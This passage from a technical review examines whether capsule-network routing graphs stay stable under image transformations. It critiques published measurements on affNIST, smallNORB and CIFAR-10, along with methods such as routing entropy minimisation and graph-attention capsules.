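Whether the links survive depends on what the transformation does to the votes. Let ûᵢⱼ be the vote of part i for whole j in the original image, and û′ᵢⱼ the same part's vote in the transformed image. Suppose that the transformation rotates all the votes for a given whole in the same way:

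û′ᵢⱼ = Rⱼ ûᵢⱼ

The rotation Rⱼ must be the same for every part, but it can differ between wholes. It acts in the sixteen-dimensional space of the votes, where it preserves lengths and angles, and it need not resemble the change in the picture. When the votes rotate this way, the links stay the same.

1. The scores start at the same values for both images, so the first coefficients are equal.
2. The weighted sum rotates with the votes: s′ⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ Rⱼ ûᵢⱼ = Rⱼ sⱼ.
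3. Squashing changes only the length of a vector, by an amount that depends only on that length, so v′ⱼ = Rⱼ vⱼ.
4. The agreement is the same as before: û′ᵢⱼ · v′ⱼ = (Rⱼ ûᵢⱼ) · (Rⱼ vⱼ) = ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ.
5. The scores therefore rise by the same amounts, and the next iteration starts from equal coefficients again.

Every coefficient stays the same in every iteration, and so does the length of each class capsule, which determines the prediction. Only the capsule's direction changes. The graph is therefore invariant and the poses are equivariant, which is the ideal behaviour.

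Peer and colleagues proved that dynamic routing cannot distinguish an input from its negative. This is a special case, in which every Rⱼ reverses the direction of the votes. They regard it as a defect and remove it by adding a learned bias term. But a fixed bias does not rotate with the votes, so in general it also breaks the second step above, and removing the symmetry that limits what the network can compute also removes what would keep its links stable.

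In the earlier example with wholes A and B, three parts cast identical votes for A and had links to A of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.76 after three iterations. If all three votes for A rotate a quarter turn, the links stay the same. If only the third part's vote for A rotates, the links become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.53. The first two parts' votes are unchanged, but their links weaken because A's output changes.

To keep its links when the image changes, a network must therefore have learned vote matrices that make all the votes for a whole rotate together. If the output of primary capsule i changes from uᵢ to u′ᵢ, the matrices must satisfy Wᵢⱼ u′ᵢ = Rⱼ Wᵢⱼ uᵢ, with the same rotation Rⱼ for every part. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because neither the margin loss nor the reconstruction loss compares votes from different viewpoints. Changes of size could also alter the links. If enlarging a digit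 lengthened all the votes, the scalar products would grow and the links would sharpen, even though the parts fitted together exactly as before.

### Pose matrices and self-routing

EM routing has an advantage here because its capsules contain pose matrices. If a change of viewpoint multiplies every part's pose Mᵢ by the same matrix G, then

(G Mᵢ) Wᵢⱼ = G (Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and all the votes change together whatever the learned matrices are. This is why Hinton and colleagues expected agreement between votes to persist as the viewpoint changes. The argument assumes that the sixteen numbers in a primary capsule behave like a real pose. Nothing in training guarantees this, and Bondarenko and colleagues found otherwise in the class capsules of their network.

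Even perfect pose matrices would not make the links exactly invariant, because EM routing measures the spread of a cluster separately along each axis. Suppose the votes for a whole have a spread of 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another. The density at the centre is then proportional to 1/(1 × 0.1), or 10. If the cluster rotates by 45 degrees, its spread along each axis becomes about 0.71, and the density falls to about 2 on the same scale. The votes agree as well as they did before, but routing could now assign some of the parts to a different whole. The problem disappears if the cluster is equally wide in every direction.

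Self-routing is more exposed to changes in pose because it computes a part's coefficients directly from the part's own output. *Capsule Network Projectors are Equivariant and Invariant Learners* (2024) uses self-routing on 3DIEBench, a benchmark of rendered three-dimensional objects, because it is efficient, requiring no iterations. The paper describes capsule networks as equivariant through their structure. But if a part's pose changes when the object turns, its coefficients will usually change too. They stay the same only if the change in pose does not affect the learned routing calculation.

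### What a shift does to the nodes

In the 2017 network, a part that moves far enough activates a different primary capsule. Sabour and colleagues call this place-coding, and they expected higher layers to record more of the position in the numbers inside the capsules. Neighbouring primary capsules are two pixels apart, so a one-pixel shift puts the part between two grid positions, and no capsule receives exactly the same input as before.

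When a 9's loop moves to a new node, its links could change even if a comparison of the two routing graphs accounts for the move, because each primary capsule has its own vote matrices. The loop's vote for the 9 changes from Wᵢⱼ u to Wₖⱼ u, and the network learned Wᵢⱼ and Wₖⱼ separately.

If capsules of the same type shared their matrices across positions, a two-pixel shift would only reorder the votes, as long as the digit stayed clear of the edge. Routing sums the votes, so their order doesn't matter, and each part would keep its coefficients at its new node. But the class capsule's output would also be the same before and after the shift, so it would no longer encode the digit's position, which capsules were supposed to preserve.

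Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem in the last layer of their EM-routing network. The capsules there share matrices across positions, but the network adds each capsule's row and column to two of the numbers in its vote. A shift then adds the same amount to every vote and moves the centre of the cluster by that amount too. EM routing depends only on distances from that centre, so the links into this layer stay the same for shifts that line up with the grid, and the pose records the movement. The same addition would not work in dynamic routing, because it would change the scalar products.

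### Accuracy on distorted digits

Capsule networks are known for handling new viewpoints largely because of one comparison in the 2017 paper. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional network on MNIST digits placed at random on a black 40-by-40-pixel canvas. The networks therefore saw many shifts in training, but no rotation, shear or scaling beyond the natural variation in handwriting. They stopped training each network when it reached about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. On affNIST, where digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees and resized by up to a fifth, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%.

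The capsule network did better than the baseline but still lost 20 percentage points, and the comparison didn't show whether routing was responsible for the advantage. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, tested this by training the same kind of capsule network with uniform links. It reached 81.8%, slightly more than with routing.

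Gu and Tresp blamed the vote matrices for the remaining errors. A matrix at one position learns only from the parts that appear there during training. When a digit rotates, an unfamiliar part can land at that position, and the matrix may then produce a meaningless vote. They therefore used one matrix per class, shared by all the primary capsules. This raised accuracy to 93.2% without any routing.

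Gu and colleagues then compared these networks with a simple convolutional network. The convolutional network uses the same two convolutional layers as the capsule network, averages each feature over the whole image, and computes the class scores from the averages. All the networks in the table reached about 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits.

| Network | Links | Accuracy on affNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
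| Convolutional network from 2017 | none | 66 |
| Capsule network from 2017 | dynamic routing | 79 |
| Same design | uniform | 82 |
| Capsule network with shared matrices | dynamic routing | 89 |
| Capsule network with shared matrices | uniform | 93 |
| Convolutional network with averaging | none | 94 |

The success of the shared matrices is bad news for the parse tree. With uniform links and one matrix Wⱼ for each class, the class capsule's weighted sum is

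sⱼ = c Σᵢ Wⱼ uᵢ = c Wⱼ Σᵢ uᵢ

where c is the fixed coefficient. The prediction depends only on the sum of all the primary capsules' outputs, so moving those outputs around the grid would not change the answer. The matrix also cannot store separate relations for loops and stems, because both use the same one. Gu and colleagues recognised that this design essentially averages features over the image, and they attribute its robustness to that averaging. The convolutional network from 2017 had no such step. Some spatial information survives because each primary capsule covers a large window, but the network became robust by giving up much of the part-whole structure that capsules are meant to represent.

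In another experiment, Gu and colleagues started with the shared-matrix network without routing and changed one component at a time. This time they did not stop training early, and the starting network averaged 93.6% on affNIST.

- Adding dynamic routing reduced accuracy to 90.1%.
- Giving each primary capsule its own matrices reduced it to 80.5%.
- Removing the squashing function reduced it to 80.4%, though accuracy on ordinary digits also fell, from 99.3% to 97.9%.
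- Removing the reconstruction loss made almost no difference.
- Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, raised accuracy to 94.7%.

The starting network's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points over five runs, so the gain from cross-entropy could be noise. The drops in accuracy from separate matrices and from removing squashing are much too large to be noise.

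Gu and colleagues attribute the original 13-point gap to the size of the convolutional windows, which were 9 by 9 pixels in the capsule network and 5 by 5 in the network it was compared with. Window size does affect the capsule network, whose accuracy rose from 61% with 3 by 3 windows to 87% with 11 by 11. But it doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. With 7 by 7 windows in both networks, the capsule network's accuracy was 76% and the other network's was 67%, even though the capsule network was slightly less accurate on ordinary digits.

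### Why removing the links costs so little

Gu and Tresp also offered a theoretical reason why routing might be unnecessary. A network can learn the product of a link's best coefficient, c*ᵢⱼ, and best matrix, W*ᵢⱼ, as a single matrix, W′ᵢⱼ = c*ᵢⱼ W*ᵢⱼ, so it doesn't need a separate coefficient. This works only if the coefficient is the same for every image. The argument therefore applies to networks whose links hardly vary, and doesn't prove that image-dependent routing would be useless.

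They tested a task on which such routing should help, recognising two digits that overlap almost completely. The network with uniform links got 95.5% right and the one with dynamic routing got 95%, so a fixed set of links was evidently enough for this task too.

Other networks give similar results on transformed images. *RobCaps* (2023) compares versions of DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. In six comparisons, the accuracies with and without dynamic routing never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points, and the version without routing was more accurate in five. Paik and colleagues trained networks on centred digits, tested them on digits at random positions, and also ran a test with rotated digits. They found no evidence that any of the five routing procedures improved generalisation to shifts or rotations.

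*Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* (2019) uses more elaborate routing and reports 96.9% accuracy on affNIST for a network that matched the usual 99.2% on ordinary digits. That is better than the convolutional network with averaging, so routing is at least compatible with high robustness. However, the architecture also differs from the 2017 one in many other ways, any of which might explain the result.

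### Toys from new viewpoints

The strongest accuracy result for capsules uses smallNORB, a set of photographs of solid toys taken from 18 directions and nine elevations. Hinton and colleagues trained an EM-routing network on six neighbouring directions and tested it on the others, including views from the opposite side. They stopped training when its error rate on the familiar directions matched that of a convolutional network, then compared the two networks on the new directions. They did the same for elevation, training on the three lowest and testing on the other six.

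| Test images | Convolutional network, error (%) | Capsule network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar directions | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| New directions | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Familiar elevations | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| New elevations | 17.8 | 12.3 |

The capsule network made about 30% fewer errors on new viewpoints than the network it was compared with, and it had 310,000 weights instead of 4.2 million. This comparison is fairer than most because the two networks were equally accurate on familiar viewpoints. *Capsule Routing via Variational Bayes* reports that its own procedure outperformed EM routing on the same task.

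But the capsule network's error rate also more than tripled when the direction changed, so it was far from invariant. The convolutional network ended in a large fully connected layer, without averaging over the whole image. On affNIST, leaving out this averaging made the 2017 baseline look much weaker than it needed to be. A convolutional network with averaging and an EM-routing network with uniform links would be useful controls. Without them, the result is good evidence for this capsule network as a whole, but not for its links.

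### Capsule lengths before and after a transformation

Mitterreiter and colleagues looked inside the network. If a capsule's length gives the probability that its part is present, the length should stay the same when the image is rotated or shifted. They recorded each capsule's length for many images, giving a list v⁽¹⁾, and for transformed versions of the same images, giving a list v⁽²⁾. They then calculated

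v⁽¹⁾ · v⁽²⁾ / (‖v⁽¹⁾‖ ‖v⁽²⁾‖)

and averaged the result over the capsules in each layer. A perfectly invariant capsule scores 1. In the main network, which has five capsule layers, the scores fell in every intermediate layer as the transformation grew stronger, whether it was a rotation, shear, change of size or shift. The primary capsules showed the same decline, as did networks with one and eight routing layers and the original 2017 design.

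Mitterreiter and colleagues call this measure a correlation, but it is a cosine because they do not subtract the averages first. Since lengths are never negative, two unrelated lists of lengths do not score zero. If both lists have average length m and average squared length q, their expected score over many images is about m²/q. Every length is below 1, so squaring it never makes it larger. Therefore q is at most m, and the expected score is at least about m.

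The primary capsules in the main network had an average length of 0.95, so even unrelated lengths would score at least 0.95. The baseline can be much lower in higher layers. A capsule with length 0.6 for one image in five and 0 for the rest has m = 0.12 and q = 0.072, which gives a baseline of 0.2. A score of 0.9 would be far above chance for this capsule but below chance for a typical primary capsule. Scores in different layers are therefore not comparable.

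The cosine can also miss a real change. If rotation halved a capsule's length on every image, the score would still be 1, even though the estimated probability that the part is present would have halved. Dead capsules could also distort a layer's average, since their tiny lengths count as much as those of active capsules. It would be easier to interpret an ordinary correlation, which unlike the cosine subtracts the averages, alongside the average change in length.

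The decline is still evidence against invariance, because invariant capsules would score 1 however strong the transformation. Place-coding could explain some of the decline in the original network, where a shifted part should activate a different capsule. It can't explain the results for the newer networks, because each of their primary capsules covers the whole image. In those networks, the nodes of the graph respond to changes that leave the digit's parts intact, though it is hard to tell from these scores how strongly.

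### Measuring the links themselves

Activations can change without affecting the links, so the stability of the links must be tested separately. Mitterreiter and colleagues show one pair of similar digits that should have the same parse tree but have visibly different ones. One pair is not enough to tell how common the problem is. For networks with dynamic routing or EM routing, there seems to be no published measurement of link stability over a whole test set.

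Researchers could measure this fairly simply by rotating every test image by ten degrees, matching each part to its new node, and averaging the absolute changes in the coefficients. They would also need to compare images of different classes to see how much the links normally vary. If rotation changes a coefficient by 0.02 on average and images of different digits differ by 0.30, the links are stable and informative. If images of different digits also differ by only 0.02, the links hardly respond to anything. Without this comparison, the near-uniform links of the original MNIST network could easily pass the test.

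The averages should also give more weight to active capsules, since the many nearly silent ones would make almost any graph look stable.

### Poses that belong to a group

Designers can build a network that guarantees stable links instead of relying on training to produce them. In *Group Equivariant Capsule Networks*, Lenssen, Fey and Libuschewski (2018) require every pose to belong to a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations of a flat image. For rotations, they represent each pose as a two-dimensional vector of length 1.

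1. Each link has a learned rotation tᵢⱼ, and part i votes by combining it with its own pose: vᵢⱼ = pᵢ ∘ tᵢⱼ.
2. The higher capsule's pose is a weighted average of the votes, rescaled to length 1.
3. The weight of each link depends on the distance between the vote and this pose, multiplied by the part's activation.
4. The network recomputes the pose with the new weights and repeats the procedure. The higher capsule's activation depends on how close the votes finally are to its pose.

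If the image rotates by g and every part's pose rotates with it, each vote becomes (g ∘ pᵢ) ∘ tᵢⱼ = g ∘ (pᵢ ∘ tᵢⱼ). All the votes rotate by g, so their average does too, and the distances stay the same. Lenssen and colleagues prove that the output poses are therefore equivariant and the activations invariant. As a step in the proof, they show that the link weights are invariant. The same reasoning applies to dynamic routing, except that here the design forces the votes to rotate together.

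The network also has to handle parts that change position. Each layer combines capsules from two-by-two blocks of positions. If the image makes a quarter turn, the part in one corner of a block moves to another corner, where the network would apply a different learned rotation to it. To prevent this, the network calculates the block's average pose and uses it to turn the positions back before choosing the learned rotations.

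Lenssen and colleagues trained this network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Accuracy was 99.02% at every angle, and the activations changed by less than 0.0001. At arbitrary angles, accuracy fell to 89.1%, still far above the 58.8% of the same convolutional network without poses. The guarantee is only approximate at these angles because the rotation requires new pixel values, whereas a quarter turn just rearranges the existing ones. The network calculates the initial poses from local changes in brightness, so they no longer rotate exactly with the image. In a test with random rotations, the output poses were off by 16 degrees on average.

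The guarantee didn't by itself produce high accuracy. On affNIST, the complete network scored 89.1%, but its capsule part alone scored 71.9%, below the 2017 network's 79%. Its capsules are also less expressive, because they can represent an object's rotation but not its stroke thickness or texture, unless someone finds a suitable group for those properties.

### Preserving the whole graph

Venkataraman, Balasubramanian and Sarma (2020), in *Building Deep Equivariant Capsule Networks*, prove a result about the graph itself. Their network, SOVNET, computes votes with convolutions that apply each learned filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart. It therefore has a separate capsule of each type for every position and orientation. For each higher capsule, the network compares every vote with all the others:

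dᵢ = Σₖ cos(vote i, vote k)

cᵢ = exp(dᵢ) / Σₖ exp(dₖ)

A vote that points in the same direction as most of the others gets a large weight. Because the cosine ignores length, lengthening all the votes would not change these weights, though it would change those in dynamic routing.

Venkataraman and colleagues define a graph with the capsules as nodes and these weights on the links. They prove that the graphs of an image and its transformed version are isomorphic, meaning that they are identical after renaming the nodes. If a loop moves and makes a quarter turn, the node for its new position and orientation replaces the old one, and its links keep their weights but go to correspondingly renamed nodes. This is a better definition of a stable graph than requiring every numbered capsule to keep its own links, because it allows for place-coding.

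The theorem covers shifts, quarter turns and combinations of the two, and extends to other transformations if the designer has a suitable convolution for them. It holds for any equivariant routing procedure, including uniform routing, so a network with completely uninformative links would satisfy it too. A wrong graph also keeps the same errors when the image turns. SOVNET's weights sum to 1 over the parts of each whole, so a part can have strong links to several wholes at once, and the graph that the theorem preserves isn't necessarily a parse tree.

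Venkataraman and colleagues then tested whether the links stay the same. They rotated test images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared the routing scores with those for the upright images, after moving each score to its new node. The mean squared difference was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for MNIST and 2 × 10⁻¹³ for CIFAR-10, which is rounding error. This confirms that the program does what the theorem requires. They did not report this measurement for angles such as ten or twenty degrees, where the theorem gives no guarantee and the result would be more informative.

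Accuracy at those angles varied a lot between datasets. SOVNET scored 97.0% on affNIST, and on MNIST it did better than the 2017 design at every range of rotation. The guarantee was much less useful on CIFAR-10. When Venkataraman and colleagues trained both models on upright photographs and tested them with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, SOVNET's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 47.6%, while the 2017 design's fell only from 68.3% to 55.6%. They attribute SOVNET's drop to its being equivariant only to quarter turns. Training on photographs with similar rotations raised its accuracy on the rotated test images to 85.4%, so in practice much of the robustness came from the training data.

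Complete invariance to rotation isn't always desirable. To classify an image, SOVNET takes the longest capsule for each class over all four orientations. It must therefore give an upside-down 9 the same label as an upright one, even if the upside-down 9 looks exactly like a 6. The capsules still record which way up the digit is, but the final step doesn't use that information.

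## Routing redesigned to give fewer and sparser graphs

Equivariant networks such as SOVNET preserve a graph when the image is rotated, whether or not the graph is useful. Other researchers have tried to improve the graphs themselves, usually by making a network produce fewer distinct graphs or by concentrating each graph on fewer links.

*Capsule networks do not need to model everything* (Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2026) presents the most thorough attempt to get fewer and sparser graphs. Sabour and colleagues had found that capsule networks do better when they can account for everything in an image. For a photograph of a dog in a cage, that means routing the bars as well as the dog, so a different cage can produce a different graph for the same kind of dog. The paper's method, routing entropy minimisation (REM), aims to make the network ignore the bars.

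### Counting the graphs

Renzulli gives the fullest account of the method in the 2024 thesis. Ideally, a capsule i that detects a distinctive part of the object should have the coefficients

cᵢⱼ = 1 if j is the class in the image, and 0 otherwise

Ordinary routing does not limit how many different graphs a network can produce for images of one class. Renzulli counts them as follows.

1. Run the test images through a trained network and save the coefficients from the last routing iteration.
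2. Round each coefficient to one of K evenly spaced levels. For MNIST, K is 11.
3. For each image, write down the rounded coefficients of all the links into the predicted class as one string. In the 2017 design, the string has 1,152 entries.
4. Collect the strings for each class in a dictionary and record how often each one occurs.

Two images share a graph only if their strings match exactly. The entropy for class j is

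Hⱼ = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of images predicted as class j that have graph g. If eight images all have the same graph, the entropy is 0 bits. If four of them share one graph, two share another and the last two have one each, it is 1.75 bits, and if all eight differ, it is 3 bits. Renzulli averages the result over the classes.

For the 2017 design on MNIST, the average was 9.53 bits. The maximum is about 10, since each digit has roughly 1,000 test images. The dictionaries contained about 8,700 different graphs for 10,000 images, so most images had a unique graph.

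High entropy doesn't show that the network parses each image differently, because it can come from many tiny fluctuations in the links. Two graphs count as different in the dictionary even if they differ in only one of 1,152 links. If each link independently had a 1% chance of rounding to an unusual value, a typical graph would differ from the most common one in about 12 links, and almost no two images would share a graph. High entropy can therefore be consistent with the finding by Peer and colleagues that the links in the original MNIST network are nearly uniform and hardly change.

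### Pruning during training

Renzulli cannot minimise this entropy directly, because rounding and counting give no useful gradient. REM instead prunes the network while it trains. Each training step also shrinks every weight θ by

λ θ · max(0, 1 − |∂L/∂θ|)

where L is the loss and λ sets the strength of the pruning. If the loss barely depends on a weight, its gradient is near zero and the weight shrinks at almost the full rate. If the gradient is 1 or more in size, the weight doesn't shrink at all. Unimportant weights drift to zero and drop out of the network.

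The table compares ordinary training with REM, both with rounded coefficients. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The first four rows use the 2017 design, and the last two use a network with an extra capsule layer.

| Images | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, REM | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, REM (%) | Weights removed (%) |
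|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.53 | 4.16 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.64 | 4.80 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 81 |
| SVHN | 7.13 | 5.23 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.26 | 4.15 | 78.4 | 79.3 | 81 |
| Dogs vs. Cats | 4.05 | 2.03 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 72 |
| Imagenette | 7.63 | 5.85 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 64 |

An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2ᴴ equally common graphs. By this measure, REM reduced the number of graphs from about 740 to 18 per digit on MNIST, and from about 77 to 18 per class on CIFAR-10. The actual number of different graphs on MNIST fell from roughly 8,700 to 780, with 9 for the digit 9 and 310 for the digit 8. REM works as designed, with almost no loss of accuracy.

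Pruning weights does not remove the corresponding links from the graph, however. The softmax gives a link a positive coefficient even if its whole vote matrix is zero. Suppose pruning leaves a primary capsule with a vote for only one of ten classes, and that link reaches a score of 2. Its coefficient is 0.45, and the other nine links each get 0.06 although they contribute nothing. If all ten votes are gone, every link has a coefficient of 0.1 for every image.

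Part of the fall in entropy may therefore come from capsules that have stopped voting, so their links no longer fluctuate. This does simplify the network, but it doesn't show whether the capsules that still vote have more consistent links than before. Renzulli could have checked this by counting graphs over those capsules alone.

The reduction also depends on leaving out the reconstruction network. When Renzulli trained with it, REM lowered the entropy only from 9.88 to 9.40 on MNIST and from 4.55 to 3.85 on CIFAR-10. Renzulli attributes this to reconstruction making the class capsules encode more about each image. In an ideal capsule network, however, the poses would encode this extra detail and the links would not change. The result suggests that the links also respond to differences in handwriting that don't affect which parts belong to the digit.

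On affNIST, the gain in accuracy seems to come from pruning itself, whether or not it leaves fewer graphs. When training stopped early, at the usual 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits, REM raised accuracy on the distorted digits from 77.9% to 81.8%, while entropy barely changed, from 8.64 to 8.45. With full training, entropy fell from 8.45 to 5.93, but accuracy rose by only two points.

### Few graphs and little variation

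REM's standard for success is few graphs per class, whereas Mitterreiter and colleagues consider it a failure when links vary little between images. These standards are compatible because the first applies to images within a class and the second to all images together. Renzulli's ideal network, in which every part sends all its weight to the correct class, would meet both perfectly. All images of a 9 would have the same graph, so the entropy would be 0, and if the ten digits were equally common, the links would vary as much as under perfect routing.

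Other kinds of network can pass one test and fail the other.

| Behaviour of the links | Entropy within a class | Variation compared with perfect routing |
|---|---|---|
| All weight goes to the correct class | 0 | 1 |
| The same links for every image | 0 | 0 |
| A random parent for each part in each image | near the maximum | 1 |
| Nearly equal links with tiny fluctuations | can be near the maximum | near 0 |

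Low entropy alone can't distinguish the first network, which would be excellent, from the second, which would be useless for explaining a particular image. Renzulli acknowledges that uniform routing has an entropy of zero. After one epoch of training, a network came close to this, with an entropy of 1.83, nearly equal links and an accuracy of 97.5%. By epoch 190, its entropy had risen to 9.41 and its accuracy to 99.6%.

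Efficient-CapsNet, a small network that computes its links in a single pass from the similarity among votes, shows most clearly that low entropy doesn't make a graph informative. Its entropy on CIFAR-10 was 0.25 before pruning and 0.005 afterwards, the lowest in the comparison. Nearly every image predicted as a given class had the same graph, so the graph revealed almost nothing about the individual image. Renzulli noticed that, except on simple image sets, the network's coefficients had collapsed to similar values and didn't form a proper parse tree.

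The one encouraging case is the distance-based routing of Peer and colleagues, which had the lowest entropy of four designs on MNIST (1.87 before pruning, or fewer than four graphs per digit). Peer and colleagues had found that links under this kind of routing vary less within a class than across classes. The two measurements come from separately trained networks, but together they suggest that the links are consistent within a class and differ between classes.

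The published results for networks trained with REM don't show whether a part's links change when the digit does, because the dictionary for 4 records only links into the capsule for 4, and the dictionary for 9 records only links into the capsule for 9. A better test would be to record all the coefficients, build a dictionary from the training images, and use it to guess the class of each test image from its graph alone. Constant links would give about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes, and ideal links would give nearly 100%. Renzulli could also have checked how many smallNORB toys seen from new directions have graphs already in the dictionary. The thesis reports that REM lowered entropy for new viewpoints, from 5.01 to 2.47 bits for the 2017 design on new elevations, but a lower entropy could come from a few new and wrong graphs.

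### Why a sparse graph can be unfaithful

A graph with ten strong links is much easier to read than one with 1,152 weak ones, but sometimes the model's decision does depend on many weak links. If 1,000 parts each contribute 0.003 to a class capsule, their total is 3, enough to give the capsule a length of 0.9. A graph of the ten largest contributions would account for 1% of that total and would misrepresent a decision that was spread over the whole image.

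Pruning is better than deleting links from a drawing of the graph because it changes the network itself. A part whose votes have been removed cannot contribute, so the graph can accurately leave it out. The remaining coefficients still need testing, because accuracy hardly depended on the polarised links that Paik and colleagues replaced, even though those links were about as sparse as links can be.

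Links that match the predicted class perfectly may still have no influence on it. If the capsule for 9 is already the longest after the first iteration, later iterations can move more weight towards it. The final links would then reflect a prediction that the votes had already determined.

Renzulli comes closest to intervening on the links by rounding the coefficients. For the 2017 design, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, on CIFAR-10. Accuracy therefore depends little on the exact coefficients, which supports using a simplified graph. Rounding can't show whether accuracy depends on the large differences between coefficients, because it preserves those differences and Renzulli chose the number of levels to keep accuracy high.

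The evidence about explanations consists of pictures. To make a heatmap, Renzulli multiplies each capsule's activity by its rounded link to the predicted class and averages over the capsules at each position:

E(m, n) = (1/O) Σₒ ‖u₍ₘ,ₙ,ₒ₎‖ · c₍ₘ,ₙ,ₒ₎

where O is the number of capsules at position (m, n). With REM, the maps for cats and dogs concentrate more on the animals and less on people and cages. On Imagenette, they highlight a fish or a golf ball and mostly ignore hands and grass. The differences are smaller on smallNORB, which Renzulli attributes to its simpler images. In a five-layer network for CIFAR-10, fewer capsules appear in the graphs with REM, which Renzulli interprets as the network relying on fewer parts.

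These maps are plausible, and a network with most of its weights removed may well have stopped responding to cages. But pruning changes both the capsules' activity and their links, and either change could produce a cleaner map. Nobody erased the highlighted regions or equalised the remaining links to see whether the predictions changed. The dictionary would make a more specific test easy. Researchers could run an image of a 9 with the full set of links from another 9, and then with the full set from a 4. If the prediction stays the same after the first swap but changes after the second, the output depends on class information in the links.

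Renzulli's thesis concludes that, even with REM, capsule networks cannot yet provide an ideal parse tree with perfectly interpretable capsules for complex images.

### Attention in place of routing

*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (Gu and Tresp, 2020) removes routing altogether. In its network, GraCapsNet, graphs connect parts with other parts. All primary capsules of one type form a graph, with one node for each position in the grid. The network has 32 of these graphs, called heads, each with 144 nodes for MNIST or 196 for CIFAR-10.

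The strength of the link between two nodes depends only on the distance between their positions pᵢ and pⱼ:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(−‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

These links are identical for every image, so they can't be a parse tree. The part that changes with the image is the attention used to combine the nodes. If the rows of X are the transformed outputs of the capsules in one head, the network calculates

Att = softmax(A X W)

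S = Attᵀ X

W is a learned matrix with one column per class. Multiplying by A mixes each capsule's output with those of its neighbours. The softmax then runs over the positions, so each class's attention weights over the parts sum to one. The rows of S are the head's votes for the classes, and the network averages these votes over the heads and squashes the result.

Because the softmax runs over the parts, a patch of sky can receive almost no attention from any class. Gu and Tresp think this is why GraCapsNet did much better than the 2017 design on CIFAR-10 (82.2% accuracy against 74.6%) but only slightly better on MNIST, where the backgrounds are black.

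The equations also guarantee that GraCapsNet's output depends on the attention, because all the classes share the same transformed capsules and differ only in how much attention they give to each one. With equal attention everywhere, every class capsule would be the same average, and the network could not tell a 4 from a 9. Trained routing networks lose hardly any accuracy under the equal-weights test, since the separate vote matrices in dynamic routing can distinguish the classes even if all the coefficients are equal.

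This is an advantage for faithfulness, but attention weights alone don't accurately measure importance because, as with routing, a part's contribution also depends on the length and direction of its vector. The explanation in Gu and Tresp averages the attention for the predicted class over all 32 heads, so a head with long vectors counts the same as one with short vectors. The attention at a position also depends on neighbouring capsules, so a bright spot may partly reflect something next to it.

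Gu and Tresp displayed these maps for randomly chosen test images. On Fashion-MNIST, the maps highlighted the handles of bags and the gap between trouser legs, and on CIFAR-10 the wings of planes and the noses of dogs. Unlike most work on capsule explanations, theirs also includes a deletion test. They ranked the pixels by relevance and replaced a 5 by 5 patch at each pixel in turn with random values, recording the model's output f after each step. The score is

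(1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

averaged over the images, where x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of steps. If an output of 0.9 falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in three steps, the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35. A higher score means that the explanation found pixels whose removal lowers the output quickly.

Attention scored higher than a random order and four gradient-based explanations of the same network: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one), and smoothed versions of both. Attention also takes much less computation, since it needs only half a forward pass per image, while smoothed integrated gradients took 500 forward and backward passes.

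On Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients did worse than the random order. Gu and Tresp conclude that existing advanced methods don't suit capsule networks. The test may be partly responsible, because randomly placed patches spread across the image and quickly destroy much of it, while patches around neighbouring pixels overlap. If so, attention's better result than the random order is more impressive. But patches of random noise also create images unlike any in the training set, so some of the drop in output may come from the noise rather than the missing part.

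The test supports using GraCapsNet's attention as a rough guide to which regions matter. Gu and Tresp did not run the test on a network with routing, so it can't show that attention explains decisions better than coupling coefficients do. The explanation is also only a heatmap, which can show that a plane's wings mattered but doesn't group wings, tail and body into a plane by checking whether their poses agree.

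### Entropy inside the routing loop

Babaei and colleagues keep dynamic routing and adjust the higher capsules in its last iteration. For each higher capsule j, they calculate

H(cⱼ) = −Σᵢ cᵢⱼ log cᵢⱼ

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ − λ H(cⱼ)

The network learns λ during training, and the value settled near 0.005. The paper interprets H as the uncertainty of the routing, and the subtraction as a penalty on uncertain capsules.

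However, the sum runs over the lower capsules, so H measures how evenly a whole draws on its parts. In the algorithm as written, the weights into each higher capsule sum to 1. A face that draws equally on two eyes, a nose and a mouth then has an entropy of 1.39, while one that draws on a single eye has an entropy of 0. The penalty is therefore larger for the face with all its parts, even though that is the better parse. To measure whether each part has a single parent, the sum would have to run over the higher capsules, as it does in the entropy loss of Venkataraman and colleagues.

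The subtraction doesn't reliably weaken a capsule either. H is a single number, and the formula subtracts the same amount from every entry of the vector sⱼ. Subtracting 0.035 from both entries of (1, 0) shortens the vector slightly, but doing the same to (−1, 0) lengthens it. Whether uncertainty counts for or against a class therefore depends on the direction its capsule points.

The network can learn to use the extra term, so the gain in accuracy may still be real, but Babaei and colleagues did not test the faithfulness or appearance of their graphs. Their comparison with REM is also misleading. They list REM at 79.3%, its result with the 2017 design, but it reached 90.4% on the same photographs with DeepCaps.

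### Agreement between scales

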